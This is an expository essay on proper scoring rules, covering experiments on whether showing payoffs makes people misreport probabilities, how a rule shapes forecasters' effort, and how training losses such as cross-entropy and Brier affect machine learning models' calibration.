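| Feedback, first two rounds | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| Feedback, last two rounds | 34.2% | 25.5% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |
| Description | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |

Showing people the incentives roughly doubled the rate of false reports. The effect was small when the stated chance was 50% and large otherwise. Only 15% of the Information group gave the true figure in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of the No Information group. These published numbers match the working paper, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), which reported error rates above 40% and the same 15%.

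Most of the mistakes were larger than a point or two. False reports in the Information group were off by 17 points on average. The students' attitudes to risk, which the experimenters measured separately, did not predict who misreported. One student explained in the exit survey that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance of winning the prize whichever urn it was.

Some of the false reports came from difficulty with arithmetic. The calculator cut the share of reports that moved towards 50% from 28.3% to 16.9%, but the share that moved in the other direction barely changed. It mainly helped students who did well on a test of careful reasoning. Using the rates of false reports for stated chances other than 50%, Danz and colleagues estimate that about 38% of the false reports would have occurred without payoff information and that another 25% came from a failure to combine the two chances. They attribute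 the remaining 37% to something else about the incentives. These shares are rough, since the calculator may not have cleared up all the confusion.

The Feedback group supports the main finding less clearly than Danz and colleagues suggest. The students made more false reports as they learned what their reports earned, but most of the additional false reports were shifted towards the nearer extreme, not towards 50%. Information about payoffs seems to disrupt honest reporting in more than one way.

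Danz and colleagues also ran a more direct test that didn't ask about beliefs. They had 162 people choose among the pairs of winning chances that the binarized rule attaches to 11 possible reports, and told them how likely each chance in a pair was to count. When the first chance was 20% likely to count, at least 70% of people did not choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. About half chose a pair attached to a report shifted toward 50%. When the first chance was 30% likely to count, a majority again did not choose the best pair.

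The same thing happened when people had to form their own beliefs. After the students drew balls from the chosen urn and updated their estimates, 11.6% of the Information group's reports were exactly 50% when the correct answer was well away from 50%, compared with 2.9% in the group without payoff information. In a separate experiment, 142 students took part in an adding contest and estimated their chance of coming first in a group of four. When students saw no payoff numbers, men put their chance about 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. The gap was only 4 points, and not statistically significant, among students who saw the payoffs. A researcher using only this second group might have concluded that men and women were equally confident.

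Danz and colleagues repeated the comparison online for the ordinary quadratic rule, with 60 people in each group, and found the same pattern as with the binarized rule. When the stated chance was not 50%, 39.2% of reports were false among people who saw the payoffs, compared with 25.6% among those who did not. Risk attitudes again did not predict false reports. Some of the hedging that researchers had attributed to risk aversion under the quadratic rule may have come from the payoff table.

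### Replications and simpler instructions

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. That makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but it didn't test whether new people would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new experiment to ask 140 conference participants about the UK National Lottery, but only eight took part, far too few to settle the question.

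A related method, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, provides better evidence. People trade a bet on the event against a lottery with known odds, and a random draw decides which of the two they play. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found that revealing the mechanism's incentives also increased false reports. Sun attributes the increase to misunderstanding, since people spent the same time on the task whether or not they saw the incentives. After surveying many such tests, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

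The Description group received simplified instructions. Its members learned that the computer would draw two random numbers, and that they would win if the urn was red and their report was above the smaller number, or if the urn was blue and their report was below the larger one. These conditions give exactly the same chances of winning as the binarized rule. When the urn is red, for example, a participant who reports r loses only if both numbers exceed r, which happens with probability (1 − r)². False reports stayed close to the No Information level, and reports did not shift significantly towards 50%. Danz and colleagues doubt that many participants worked out what the description implied, and they are uneasy about a method that succeeds because people don't see the incentives it relies on.

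Healy's lecture slides describe a format that doesn't require the forecaster to combine probabilities. In each of 100 rows, she chooses between $8 if it rains and a lottery that pays $8 with a stated probability, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. If she believes the chance of rain is 80%, she should prefer the bet on rain up to about row 80 and the lottery after that. Her choice in one randomly drawn row determines her payment. Lying would mean choosing the option she likes less in some rows, so honesty requires only that she choose what she prefers in each row.

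Paying a flat fee and asking people for their beliefs may be simpler still. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared reports not paid for accuracy with the binarized rule and the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, and found that the two incentive schemes required significantly more mental effort. An earlier online comparison of the same methods found no difference in average accuracy when people reported probabilities they had been given, a task so easy that incentives have little to improve.

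### Preference or misunderstanding?

These findings suggest that people may report differently under different rules because the penalties are unfamiliar, rather than because they dislike risk or loss. Hiding the payoffs isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Forecasters have to see the payoffs either to hedge on purpose or to misread them, so both kinds of forecaster would report more honestly without the numbers.

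Risk aversion over money should not affect reports under the binarized rule, and the calculator does the arithmetic. Even with both, students misreported 39.8% of the chances other than 50%, about twice the rate in the No Information group. Some may have wanted similar chances of winning whichever urn was selected, even if that slightly lowered their overall chance, which is a preference that expected utility does not allow. Others may have seen that moving from 0.8 to 0.7 loses 5 points on one urn and gains 15 on the other, and assumed the change was worth making.

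Healy's ratio of loss to gain implies that, under every proper rule, a small step towards the centre from a report of 0.8 gains four times as much in the unlikely outcome as it loses in the likely one. Someone misled by this ratio alone would therefore hedge under all three rules. Misunderstanding can produce differences between rules only if people also react to the size or look of the numbers, such as the steep logarithmic penalties near certainty or a payment with a minus sign.

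Moving the safe report away from one half would help to separate the explanations. Healy's list of rows is equivalent to a proper rule whose safe report is 0, the only report that gives the same chance of winning whether or not it rains. At a report of one half, the chance is 87.5% if it rains and 37.5% if it doesn't. Under this rule, people who want safety should therefore shade their reports towards 0, while people who treat one half as a natural way to say "I don't know" should still report one half.

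A fuller test would randomly assign people to one of the three rules and vary what they are told. Within each rule, one group would see the payoffs, a second would see them and have a calculator, and a third would be told only that honest reporting is in their interest. If the rules produced different reports only when people saw the payoffs, the display would be responsible. If the calculator then removed the difference, misunderstanding would be the likely cause. If the difference remained, a preference would be more plausible. Danz and colleagues used only quadratic scores, so their results can't show whether Palfrey and Wang's logarithmic group reported cautiously because they misread the penalty. That remains a reasonable explanation, since neither smooth risk aversion nor Palley's version of loss aversion predicts a gap of that size.

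## How the rule decides how much effort a forecaster spends

Risk aversion, loss aversion and confusion can all make a forecaster's report differ from her belief. The scoring rule can also change the belief itself, because forming a belief takes effort. A better-informed belief earns a higher expected score under any strictly proper rule, but the size of the gain depends on the rule, so the rule affects whether she finds it worthwhile to study the evidence further.

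### What a look at the evidence is worth

Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecaster who believes p and reports it. On the common scale,

quadratic: G(p) = (2p − 1)²

logarithmic: G(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

spherical: G(p) = (√2·√(p² + (1 − p)²) − 1) / (√2 − 1).

A signal is anything that might change her belief. Her possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her old one. The gain from the signal is the average of G over the new beliefs, minus G at the old belief. This equals the score she would lose, on average, if she saw the signal but still reported her old belief. The weights that set the penalty for an error therefore also set the value of information. Under the logarithmic rule, the gain is the number of bits of information that the signal carries about the weather.

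Suppose the forecaster starts with a belief of 0.5 and can consult an almanac that is equally likely to move it to 0.4 or 0.6. Under the quadratic rule, her expected score is 0 at 0.5 and 0.04 at either new belief, so the almanac is worth 0.04. On another day she starts at 0.9 and can order a satellite image that will either raise her belief to 0.99 or lower it to 0.5. The two possible beliefs must average 0.9, so the chance of moving to 0.99 is 40/49, or about 82%. Her expected score is 0.64 at 0.9 and 0.9604 at 0.99, so the image is worth 40/49 × 0.9604 − 0.64 = 0.144.

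| Signal | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almanac: from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.048 |
| Satellite image: from 0.9 to 0.99 or 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.144 | 0.111 |

The almanac is worth most under the spherical rule, which has the most weight near one half. The image is worth most under the logarithmic rule, which has the most weight near certainty.

If opening the almanac takes 0.035 points' worth of time and trouble, a forecaster scored by the logarithmic rule won't open it and will report 0.5. Under the quadratic and spherical rules, she will open it and report 0.4 or 0.6. At 0.045 points, she will open it only under the spherical rule. If getting the image takes 0.13 points' worth of effort, she will order it under the logarithmic and quadratic rules but report 0.9 without it under the spherical rule. At 0.18 points, she will order it only under the logarithmic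 rule.

All of these reports are honest, although the logarithmic forecaster who skipped the almanac might seem to be hedging. Outcomes can sometimes show whether she was. If she had read the almanac and then reported 0.55 instead of 0.6, it would rain after 60% of her 55% forecasts. If she never read it, it would rain after half of her 50% forecasts, and she would be perfectly calibrated but less informative.

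### Why a rough answer costs so little

Forecasters also need effort to turn evidence into a number. Deciding whether the evidence supports 0.50 or 0.55 takes thought, and getting it right earns very little. An error of 0.05 lowers the expected score by these amounts:

| Belief and report | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 0.5, reports 0.55 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
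| Believes 0.7, reports 0.75 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Believes 0.9, reports 0.95 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

If each point on the common scale pays $10, the error costs between 7 and 12 cents at a belief of one half. For small errors, the loss grows with the square of the error, so an error half as large costs only two or three cents. A forecaster who dislikes mental arithmetic will soon settle for a round number, even if she is risk neutral and fully understands the rule. She should round more coarsely where the rule has little weight, so near one half under the logarithmic rule and near certainty under the spherical rule.

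Under the logarithmic rule, a little extra care can bring a report closer to the true probability without raising its expected score. *Effective Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts* shows that under the quadratic and spherical rules, the expected score always falls as the report gets further from the true distribution, given a suitable measure of distance. For the quadratic rule on a yes/no event, distance in probability points is a suitable measure. It isn't for the logarithmic rule because, by Machete's results, a cautious guess can have a higher expected score than a closer but overconfident one.

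No rule can give strong incentives at every belief if payments are limited. Schlag and colleagues compare rules whose payments stay within the same range and prove that, for any rule other than the quadratic, the quadratic rule penalises small errors more strongly near some belief. Treating each rule as a collection of bets explains why. If payments must stay between 0 and 1, a rule can offer at most two contracts in total. The quadratic rule spreads two contracts evenly over all prices, so any other rule must offer fewer near some price. The result doesn't establish which beliefs matter, though, and the spherical rule still gives stronger incentives than the quadratic near one half.

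### Buying precision a little at a time

*Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (Osband, 1989) seems to be the earliest work to treat a scoring rule as payment for research. In its model, a planner asks an agent of unknown skill to forecast the mean of an uncertain quantity. The agent can make the forecast more precise at a constant cost per unit of precision, but the planner can't verify the cost or the precision. The planner wants to minimise the sum of the losses from bad planning and the payments to the agent. The quadratic rule is optimal under Osband's constraints, according to *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020). Osband also found that competition between agents is usually worth much more to the planner than letting agents reveal their skill through the contract they choose.

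Clemen (2002), in *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules*, gives conditions under which a strictly proper rule can lead an expert to gather exactly as much information as the decision maker would want. The expert chooses a sample size before seeing any data. The paper does not rank the familiar rules.

An employer who uses a forecast to make a decision can align the forecaster's interests with its own by paying her the whole profit from that decision, minus a fixed fee. Her gain from any signal then equals the increase in profit it brings, so she acquires the signal whenever it is worth the effort. The payment is a proper score whose weights come from the employer's decisions, as in Levinstein's account. However, the forecaster bears all the risk, which a risk-averse person would dislike.

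*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) compares the familiar rules directly. In its model, a forecaster must state the chance that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow. At first she considers every bias equally likely. Today she can flip the coin as often as she likes, at a cost of c per flip. If she sees k heads in n flips, she puts the chance of heads at (k + 1)/(n + 2). Weather forecasters face a similar choice when they decide how many simulations to run from slightly different starting conditions, since each run takes computing time and adds another sample of tomorrow's weather.

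Each flip moves her belief less than the one before. After n flips, the gain from one more is about

p(1 − p) w(p) / (2n²),

where w is the rule's weight function. She stops when this falls below c, after about √(p(1 − p) w(p) / (2c)) flips. Under the logarithmic rule, p(1 − p) w(p) is the same for every p, so she flips about equally often whatever the coin. On the common scale, with a cost of 0.00001 per flip, the formula gives:

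| | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, true chance 0.5 | 269 | 316 | 347 |
| Typical error, in points | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Flips, true chance 0.9 | 269 | 190 | 144 |
| Typical error, in points | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

To decide which rule is best overall, we have to choose how to count errors. Neyman and colleagues scale each rule so that a report of one half scores 0 and a forecaster who knows every coin's bias scores 1 on average. They then find the rule that minimises the average error, or the average of some power of it, when flips are very cheap. Neyman gives the efficiency of the familiar rules relative to the best possible one, which has a value of 1:

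| Power of the error | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.905 | 0.853 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.946 | 0.899 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.979 | 0.940 |
| 16 | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| 128 | 0.951 | 0.984 | 0.995 |

The logarithmic rule does best when we measure the average error or the average squared error. Higher powers count large errors more heavily, and the largest errors tend to occur with coins whose probability of heads is near one half, because their flips vary most. As the power rises, the quadratic rule does better, and eventually the spherical rule does too. The formulas are exact only as the cost per flip approaches zero, but simulations with higher costs gave qualitatively similar results.

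The logarithmic rule's advantage also depends on the scaling. On the common scale, the average error is about 3% larger under the quadratic rule than under the logarithmic rule, and 7% larger under the spherical rule. The average squared error is almost the same under the logarithmic and quadratic rules.

The size of the payments matters more than any of these differences. The average error is proportional to the fourth root of the cost per flip, and multiplying the payments by ten has the same effect as dividing that cost by ten, so it reduces the error by about 44%. Doubling the payments reduces the error by 16%, which more than makes up for using the spherical rule instead of the logarithmic, even on Neyman's scale. But larger payments that encourage more research can also increase hedging, as they did in Burkina Faso.

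### Rules that pay for a single look

An employer who knows the forecaster's starting belief and only wants her to look at one signal can do far better than any of the three rules. Li and colleagues looked for the proper rule that gives the signal the highest value when all payments must lie between 0 and 1. The best rule consists of bets at a single price, equal to the forecaster's starting belief, so any signal that changes her belief moves it above or below that price. The expected score, plotted against belief, forms a V with its point at the starting belief.

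For a forecaster who starts at 0.5, such a rule pays 1 if the outcome she called more likely happens, and nothing otherwise. The almanac increases her chance of being paid from 50% to 60%, so it raises her expected payment by 0.1. Within the same payment limits, it raises her expected payment by only 0.010 under the quadratic rule and 0.014 under the spherical rule. The logarithmic rule cannot be fitted within these limits because its payments are unbounded.

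For a forecaster who starts with a 0.9 probability of rain, the rule pays 1/9 if she reports 0.9 or more and it rains, and 1 if she reports less than 0.9 and it stays dry. Before she sees the satellite image, either choice has an expected payment of 0.1. Seeing the image raises her expected payment to about 0.182, a gain of 0.082. The gain is 0.036 under the quadratic rule and 0.033 under the spherical rule.

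The almanac is the worst case for the quadratic rule. Li and colleagues prove that if a signal is worth v under the best rule, it is worth at least v² under the quadratic rule, and sometimes exactly v². The relative shortfall is largest for weak signals. If the new belief has a standard deviation of σ, the quadratic rule achieves at least a fraction σ of the best possible gain, and σ is only 0.1 for the almanac.

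The quadratic rule looks better when the designer doesn't know the starting belief. No single rule can then guarantee much for weak signals, and Li and colleagues show that the quadratic rule's guarantee is within a factor of 32 of the best, which leaves a lot of room for other rules to do better. But to use the V-shaped rule, a designer needs to know only the starting belief, not the details of the signal, and can often estimate it from past cases.

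The V-shaped rule is poorly suited to eliciting a precise probability because it is proper but not strictly proper. Every report on the same side of the starting belief earns the same payments, so a forecaster who starts at 0.5 and comes to believe 0.6 would expect to score just as well by reporting 0.95. When the starting belief is 0.5, the expected score follows the same V as under the linear rule, but the V-shaped rule only allows exaggeration, while the linear rule rewards it.

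Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule breaks the ties with almost no loss of incentive to gather information. This works for a perfect maximiser, but if the mixture contains 1% of the quadratic rule and the top payment is $10, an error of 0.05 costs the forecaster only about 0.025 cents. Few people would do any arithmetic to save that, so forecasters may still report careless numbers under a rule that pays them well to gather information.

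Li and colleagues were thinking partly of students who grade each other's work on several criteria. Scoring each criterion separately and averaging the scores can give students very little incentive to read carefully. Suppose there are n criteria, and a careful reading has a 1/n chance of revealing the true mark on each. With averaging, the gain from reading shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the student instead reads the work and then chooses which criterion will count, the gain stays roughly constant.

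Risk aversion changes these rules but not their basic form. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) assumes exponential utility and finds that, for yes/no events, the best rule still needs only two sets of payments, one for reports on each side of the starting belief. In the paper's example, a signal moves a belief of 0.5 to 0.25 or 0.75, and the forecaster earns 1 for naming the correct outcome. A risk-neutral forecaster would pay up to 0.25 for the signal. A risk-averse forecaster whose risk tolerance is 1.44 times the top payment would pay slightly more, up to 0.263, because seeing the signal also makes her payment less uncertain. If her risk tolerance were a fifth of the top payment, the paper's formula gives a maximum of 0.136.

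Liu and Saona also show that a fixed set of money payments can reveal little if it must work for every degree of risk aversion. Apart from rules that ignore the forecaster's report, the only ones that qualify pay a higher amount if the outcome she called more likely occurs and a lower amount if it doesn't. They reveal only whether her belief is above or below one half.

The familiar rules have no general ranking for effort, because the best choice depends on what the agent can learn and what the designer already knows. In Wu (2024), *Incentivizing Information Acquisition*, the agent chooses the precision of a signal about a quantity. The rule that produces the most precision pays the whole budget if the report is close enough to the truth and nothing otherwise. When the designer doesn't know the agent's cost of acquiring information, *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification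 in Online Principal-Agent* (2025) gives an algorithm that searches for the best rule through repeated interactions with the agent.

### Does payment make people work harder?

There is much less evidence on people than there is theory. In the earlier comparisons of paid and unpaid reports, paying by score sometimes improved accuracy and sometimes didn't, perhaps partly because the tasks differed. Schlag and colleagues note that calculating a probability from draws or dice takes real effort, so payment is likely to matter. Payment may matter less when people predict what another player will do, because they may be able to judge that by intuition.

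According to Schlag and colleagues' survey, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2011) and Gächter and Renner (2010) found that people's choices in games matched their stated beliefs more closely when they were paid for accuracy. This fits the idea that payment makes people think harder, but the effect in Gächter and Renner's experiment was statistically weak, and subjects there may have stated beliefs that justified what they had already done. Hoffmann (2013) found that people made fewer plainly bad choices when asked for their beliefs at the same time, which suggests that the question alone can prompt some thought.

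None of these experiments varied the proper rule. The comparisons of proper rules described earlier gave subjects no information to buy, so they can't show whether people gather more information under one rule than another. Experimenters could test this directly by selling both the almanac and the satellite image to two groups, one paid by the logarithmic rule and the other by the spherical rule. They would set each signal's price between its values under the two rules. If effort responds to the rule, the logarithmic group should buy more images and fewer almanacs than the spherical group. A general difference in caution or diligence between the groups would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

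Differences in effort probably don't explain why Palfrey and Wang's logarithmic group stayed closer to 50%. On the common scale, the logarithmic rule gives little reward for refining beliefs near one half, but Palfrey and Wang used a steeper version. Under their payments, a clue that moved a student from 50% to 40% or 60% was worth about 0.0091 points under the logarithmic rule and 0.0100 under the quadratic. This 9% difference in the reward for thinking is unlikely to explain reports that were 38% closer to one half, unless many students were almost exactly undecided about whether to make the effort.

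## Why a model trained on different losses gives different probabilities

Changing the scoring rule used to train a model can change its probabilities without any hedging, because the model usually has no earlier belief to misstate.

A loss is a score with its sign reversed, and training makes the average loss as small as it can. Machine learning researchers call the logarithmic loss cross-entropy and use it by default. The main alternative is the quadratic loss, or Brier loss.

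### When all proper losses agree

Suppose we train a model to state the chance that an answer is correct. Each kind of question has a true rate p of correct answers, and the model reports r. Under any strictly proper rule, the average loss is lowest when r = p for every kind of question.

All strictly proper losses lead to the same probabilities if the data are unlimited, the model can represent every true rate, and training finds the lowest possible loss. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, call the choice of rule "largely insignificant" in this case. They add that forecasting models rarely match the process they are meant to describe, and that data are always finite.

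### A model that cannot match every rate

Most classifiers first compute log-odds z and then convert them to a probability r. Let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. By the formulas for the weight function w, the slope of the loss in r is (r − y)w(r). A small change in z changes r by r(1 − r) times as much, so the slope of the loss in the log-odds is

(r − y) · w(r) · r(1 − r).

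This slope is the gradient, and training moves the log-odds in the opposite direction. The average of y over many answers of the same kind approaches the true rate p.

Now take two equally common types of question, with true rates of 0.6 and 0.99. The model has a single adjustable number, a, and must report log-odds of a for the first type and 2a for the second. Matching both rates would take log-odds of 0.41 and 4.60, and the second is more than eleven times the first, so no value of a fits both. The best compromise satisfies

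(r₁ − 0.6) w(r₁) r₁(1 − r₁) + 2(r₂ − 0.99) w(r₂) r₂(1 − r₂) = 0,

where the 2 appears because the second log-odds move twice as fast as a. Under the logarithmic loss, w(r)r(1 − r) is constant, which reduces the equation to r₁ + 2r₂ = 2.58. Solving it numerically for each loss gives:

| Loss | Best a | Report, true rate 0.6 | Report, true rate 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1.16 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
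| Quadratic | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Spherical | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The logarithmic loss has by far the most weight near certainty, so minimizing it leaves a larger error on the first type and a smaller one on the second. Minimizing the spherical loss does the opposite. More data wouldn't change these numbers, but with a second parameter, so that each type had its own log-odds, all three losses would give 0.6 and 0.99.

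The differences could affect decisions. Only the logarithmic model would lead someone who acts on any answer rated above 0.75 to act on the first type, which would be a mistake. It is also the only model that would lead someone with a threshold of 0.9 to act on the second type, which would be correct.

The expected calibration error (ECE), a standard measure of calibration, barely reflects these differences. It groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and it is 0.12 for all three models. Two models can have the same ECE and still give different probabilities for every question.

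Wessel and colleagues studied the same problem in forecasts of UK wind speeds. They trained simple statistical models, neural networks and generative models, and none of them, including the more flexible ones, gave calibrated forecasts of extreme winds. Adding a penalty for miscalibrated extremes to the loss improved those forecasts but worsened forecasts of ordinary winds. They also cite earlier findings that a quadratic type of loss for quantities produces narrower forecasts than the logarithmic loss does.

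If a model can't get every probability right, its designer can choose the loss according to which errors do the most harm. *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks* (Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2026) does this for estimates of a treatment's average effect. One common method divides each treated patient's outcome by the estimated probability that the patient would receive the treatment. Estimating 0.02 instead of 0.01 halves that patient's influence on the result, while estimating 0.51 instead of 0.50 hardly changes it.

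Plaud and colleagues work out how sharply the error in the final estimate of a treatment effect grows around each probability, and use that as the loss's weight function. By their formulas, the weight is about 42,000 times as large at 0.99 as at 0.5, compared with 25 times for the logarithmic loss. On standard benchmarks, the new loss gave more accurate estimates than the logarithmic loss. Both losses are strictly proper, so a perfect model with unlimited data would give the same probabilities under either one.

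### When minimising a proper loss gives calibration

Training on a proper loss does not always produce calibrated probabilities, as Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* Many practitioners assume that it does, and the paper quotes this claim about logistic regression from the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular software library.

In one counterexample, a single measurement x predicts one of two equally common labels. For label 0, x is spread evenly from −3 to 1, and for label 1, from −1 to 3. The true chance of label 1 is therefore 0 when x is below −1, one half when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1. Logistic regression has to fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest logarithmic loss rises from about 0.19 to 0.81 between −1 and 1, where the true chance stays at one half. Logistic regression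 could instead output 0.5 for every x, which would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

Suppose we can replace each probability a model reports with any other, as long as identical reports get the same replacement. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such replacement would lower its expected loss. In the two-type example, replacing 0.76 with 0.6 and 0.91 with 0.99 would lower the loss, so the model is miscalibrated.

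A second version of the theorem allows only gradual adjustments, because a neural network can't make arbitrary replacements. It uses smooth calibration error, which is the largest correlation between the model's errors and any gradually changing function of its report. For the quadratic loss, the square of this error is at most the reduction in loss that gradual adjustments could achieve. If they could lower the loss by at most 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

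This may explain why large networks are often well calibrated. A few extra layers are enough to make a gradual adjustment, so a network trained until no easy improvement remains has probably already made it. Logistic regression cannot make such adjustments. But the argument depends on the loss on new data, and training lowers the loss on the training data. Błasiok and colleagues think this is why earlier image classifiers, which fitted small datasets almost perfectly, were poorly calibrated.

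Later work extends the theory to finite samples. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) bounds the smooth calibration error of models trained with either the quadratic or the logarithmic loss plus a penalty on large parameters. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) studies how closely the calibration error on a sample matches the error on new data, and relates calibration error to the direction in which changing the predictions would lower the loss fastest.

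A low loss on its own is weak evidence of calibration. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) points out that a complex model can reach a low loss by being accurate, even if it is poorly calibrated. For example, a model that always reports 0.9 and is right 99% of the time has an average squared error of 0.018, lower than the 0.21 of a perfectly calibrated model that always reports 0.7.

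These guarantees also don't imply that two losses will produce the same probabilities. In the two-type example, a model that reports 0.795 for every question is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that reports 0.6 for one type and 0.99 for the other.

### How the loss steers training

Even a model that could represent every true rate has to reach those rates in small steps, and the size of each step depends on the gradient. For an answer that turns out to be wrong, the usual textbook formulas give these gradients:

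| Reported chance of being right | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Under the logarithmic loss, a more confident mistake produces a larger correction. Under the quadratic and spherical losses, the correction almost disappears near certainty, because r(1 − r) shrinks towards zero and their weights do not grow to compensate. The contrast is smaller on the common scale, but at r = 0.99 the logarithmic gradient is still 18 times the quadratic one and 41 times the spherical one.

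Small gradients can make training much slower. Suppose training changed the log-odds of this one answer directly, at a speed proportional to the gradient. Moving its probability from 0.99 to 0.5 would then take about ten times as long under the textbook quadratic loss as under the logarithmic loss. Starting from 0.999, it would take about 65 times as long. If training stops before the two models converge, they will give different probabilities, even though more training would have brought them to the same one.

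The slow correction comes from combining the loss with log-odds, not from the loss alone. Plaud and colleagues describe how to match each proper loss with its own function for converting the model's raw output into a probability. The function has a slope of 1/w(r), which cancels the weight w(r) and leaves a gradient of r − y for every loss. For the logarithmic loss, the matching function is the usual conversion from log-odds. For the quadratic loss, it is a straight line, so the raw output may fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

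*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* compared all three losses on models that write text one token, or word piece, at a time. Among translation and summarisation models trained from scratch, those trained with the logarithmic loss learned fastest and gave the best results, followed by those trained with the spherical loss and then the quadratic loss. The researchers suggest that the logarithmic loss's larger early gradients helped. They also note that they took their training settings from earlier work with that loss, so the comparison may favour it.

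If an untrained model spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens, the gradient on the raw score of the correct token is about 1 under the logarithmic loss, 0.006 under the spherical loss and 0.00006 under the quadratic loss. Many training algorithms rescale gradients automatically, which would reduce the disadvantage of the spherical and quadratic losses.

The results changed when the researchers trained models with the logarithmic loss first and switched to another loss for the final stage. On English-to-German translation, BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to human translations, rose from 27.6 to 28.0 with the quadratic loss and to 28.1 with the spherical loss. In a separate test, they taught two larger language models to follow instructions. Across four translation tasks, the smaller model's average BLEU was 20.9 with the quadratic loss and 17.6 with the logarithmic loss. The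 larger model's averages were 22.4 and 20.7.

BLEU measures the quality of the text, not of the probabilities, so the scores recorded during the final stage are more relevant here. As the model's quadratic and spherical scores improved, its logarithmic score fell significantly. The same ideal model optimizes all three scores, but an imperfect model can move closer to it by one measure and further away by another. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) has since applied squared scoring to text generators that work with continuous quantities instead of choosing tokens directly.

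The bounded losses also penalize errors in small probabilities only slightly. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* gives an example with 100 possible labels, where the target probability is 0.901 for one label and 0.001 for each of the others. A model that reports 1 for the first label and 0 for the rest has an expected spherical score of 0.9010, compared with a best possible score of 0.9011. Its expected quadratic score is 0.802, compared with a best possible 0.812. Its expected logarithmic score is minus infinity.

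### Small samples and wrong labels

With limited data, a flexible network can memorise its training labels. If each input appears only once, its observed rate is either 0 or 1, so every proper loss is lowest when the network is certain of the label it saw. The losses differ in how strongly they push the network towards certainty. When the network already gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the standard formula gives a gradient of 0.01 under the logarithmic loss and 0.0002 under the quadratic loss. We might therefore expect the quadratic loss to produce less overconfidence.

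Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, ran a comparison that bears on this. They trained image classifiers on small samples and changed only the loss. They also tested a new loss, GenCE, which divides the probability of the correct label by the sum of the probabilities that the network gives that label across a batch of images. They prove that GenCE is strictly proper under mild conditions. The ECE of one network, averaged over five runs, was:

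| Dataset | Training images | Cross-entropy | Brier | GenCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 0.078 | 0.077 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.106 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 0.151 | 0.143 | 0.103 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 0.283 | 0.276 | 0.223 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 5,000 | 0.230 | 0.221 | 0.132 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 2,000 | 0.329 | 0.326 | 0.238 |

Brier loss always gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy, but by less than 0.01. Cutting the sample from 5,000 images to 2,000 raised the ECE by between 0.07 and 0.13 under either loss, so the amount of data mattered far more than the choice between these two. GenCE did much better on most of the samples, which shows that changing the proper loss can have a large effect. Unlike the three standard losses, it compares each prediction with the others in the batch.

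Sarkar (2026), in *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification*, found a difference in the other direction. In small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the ECE was 0.038 with cross-entropy and 0.055 with Brier loss. Temperature scaling, which multiplies a network's raw scores by one number chosen on separate data, lowered these to 0.021 and 0.023 respectively. The networks seem to have differed mainly in their overall level of confidence, which a single number can correct. Sarkar treats the results as descriptive because there were only five runs per loss.

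Temperature scaling can make models agree without making their probabilities correct. In the two-type example, it would multiply a by a constant. If we chose the constant to minimize the logarithmic loss, as is usual, all three models would report 0.76 and 0.91.

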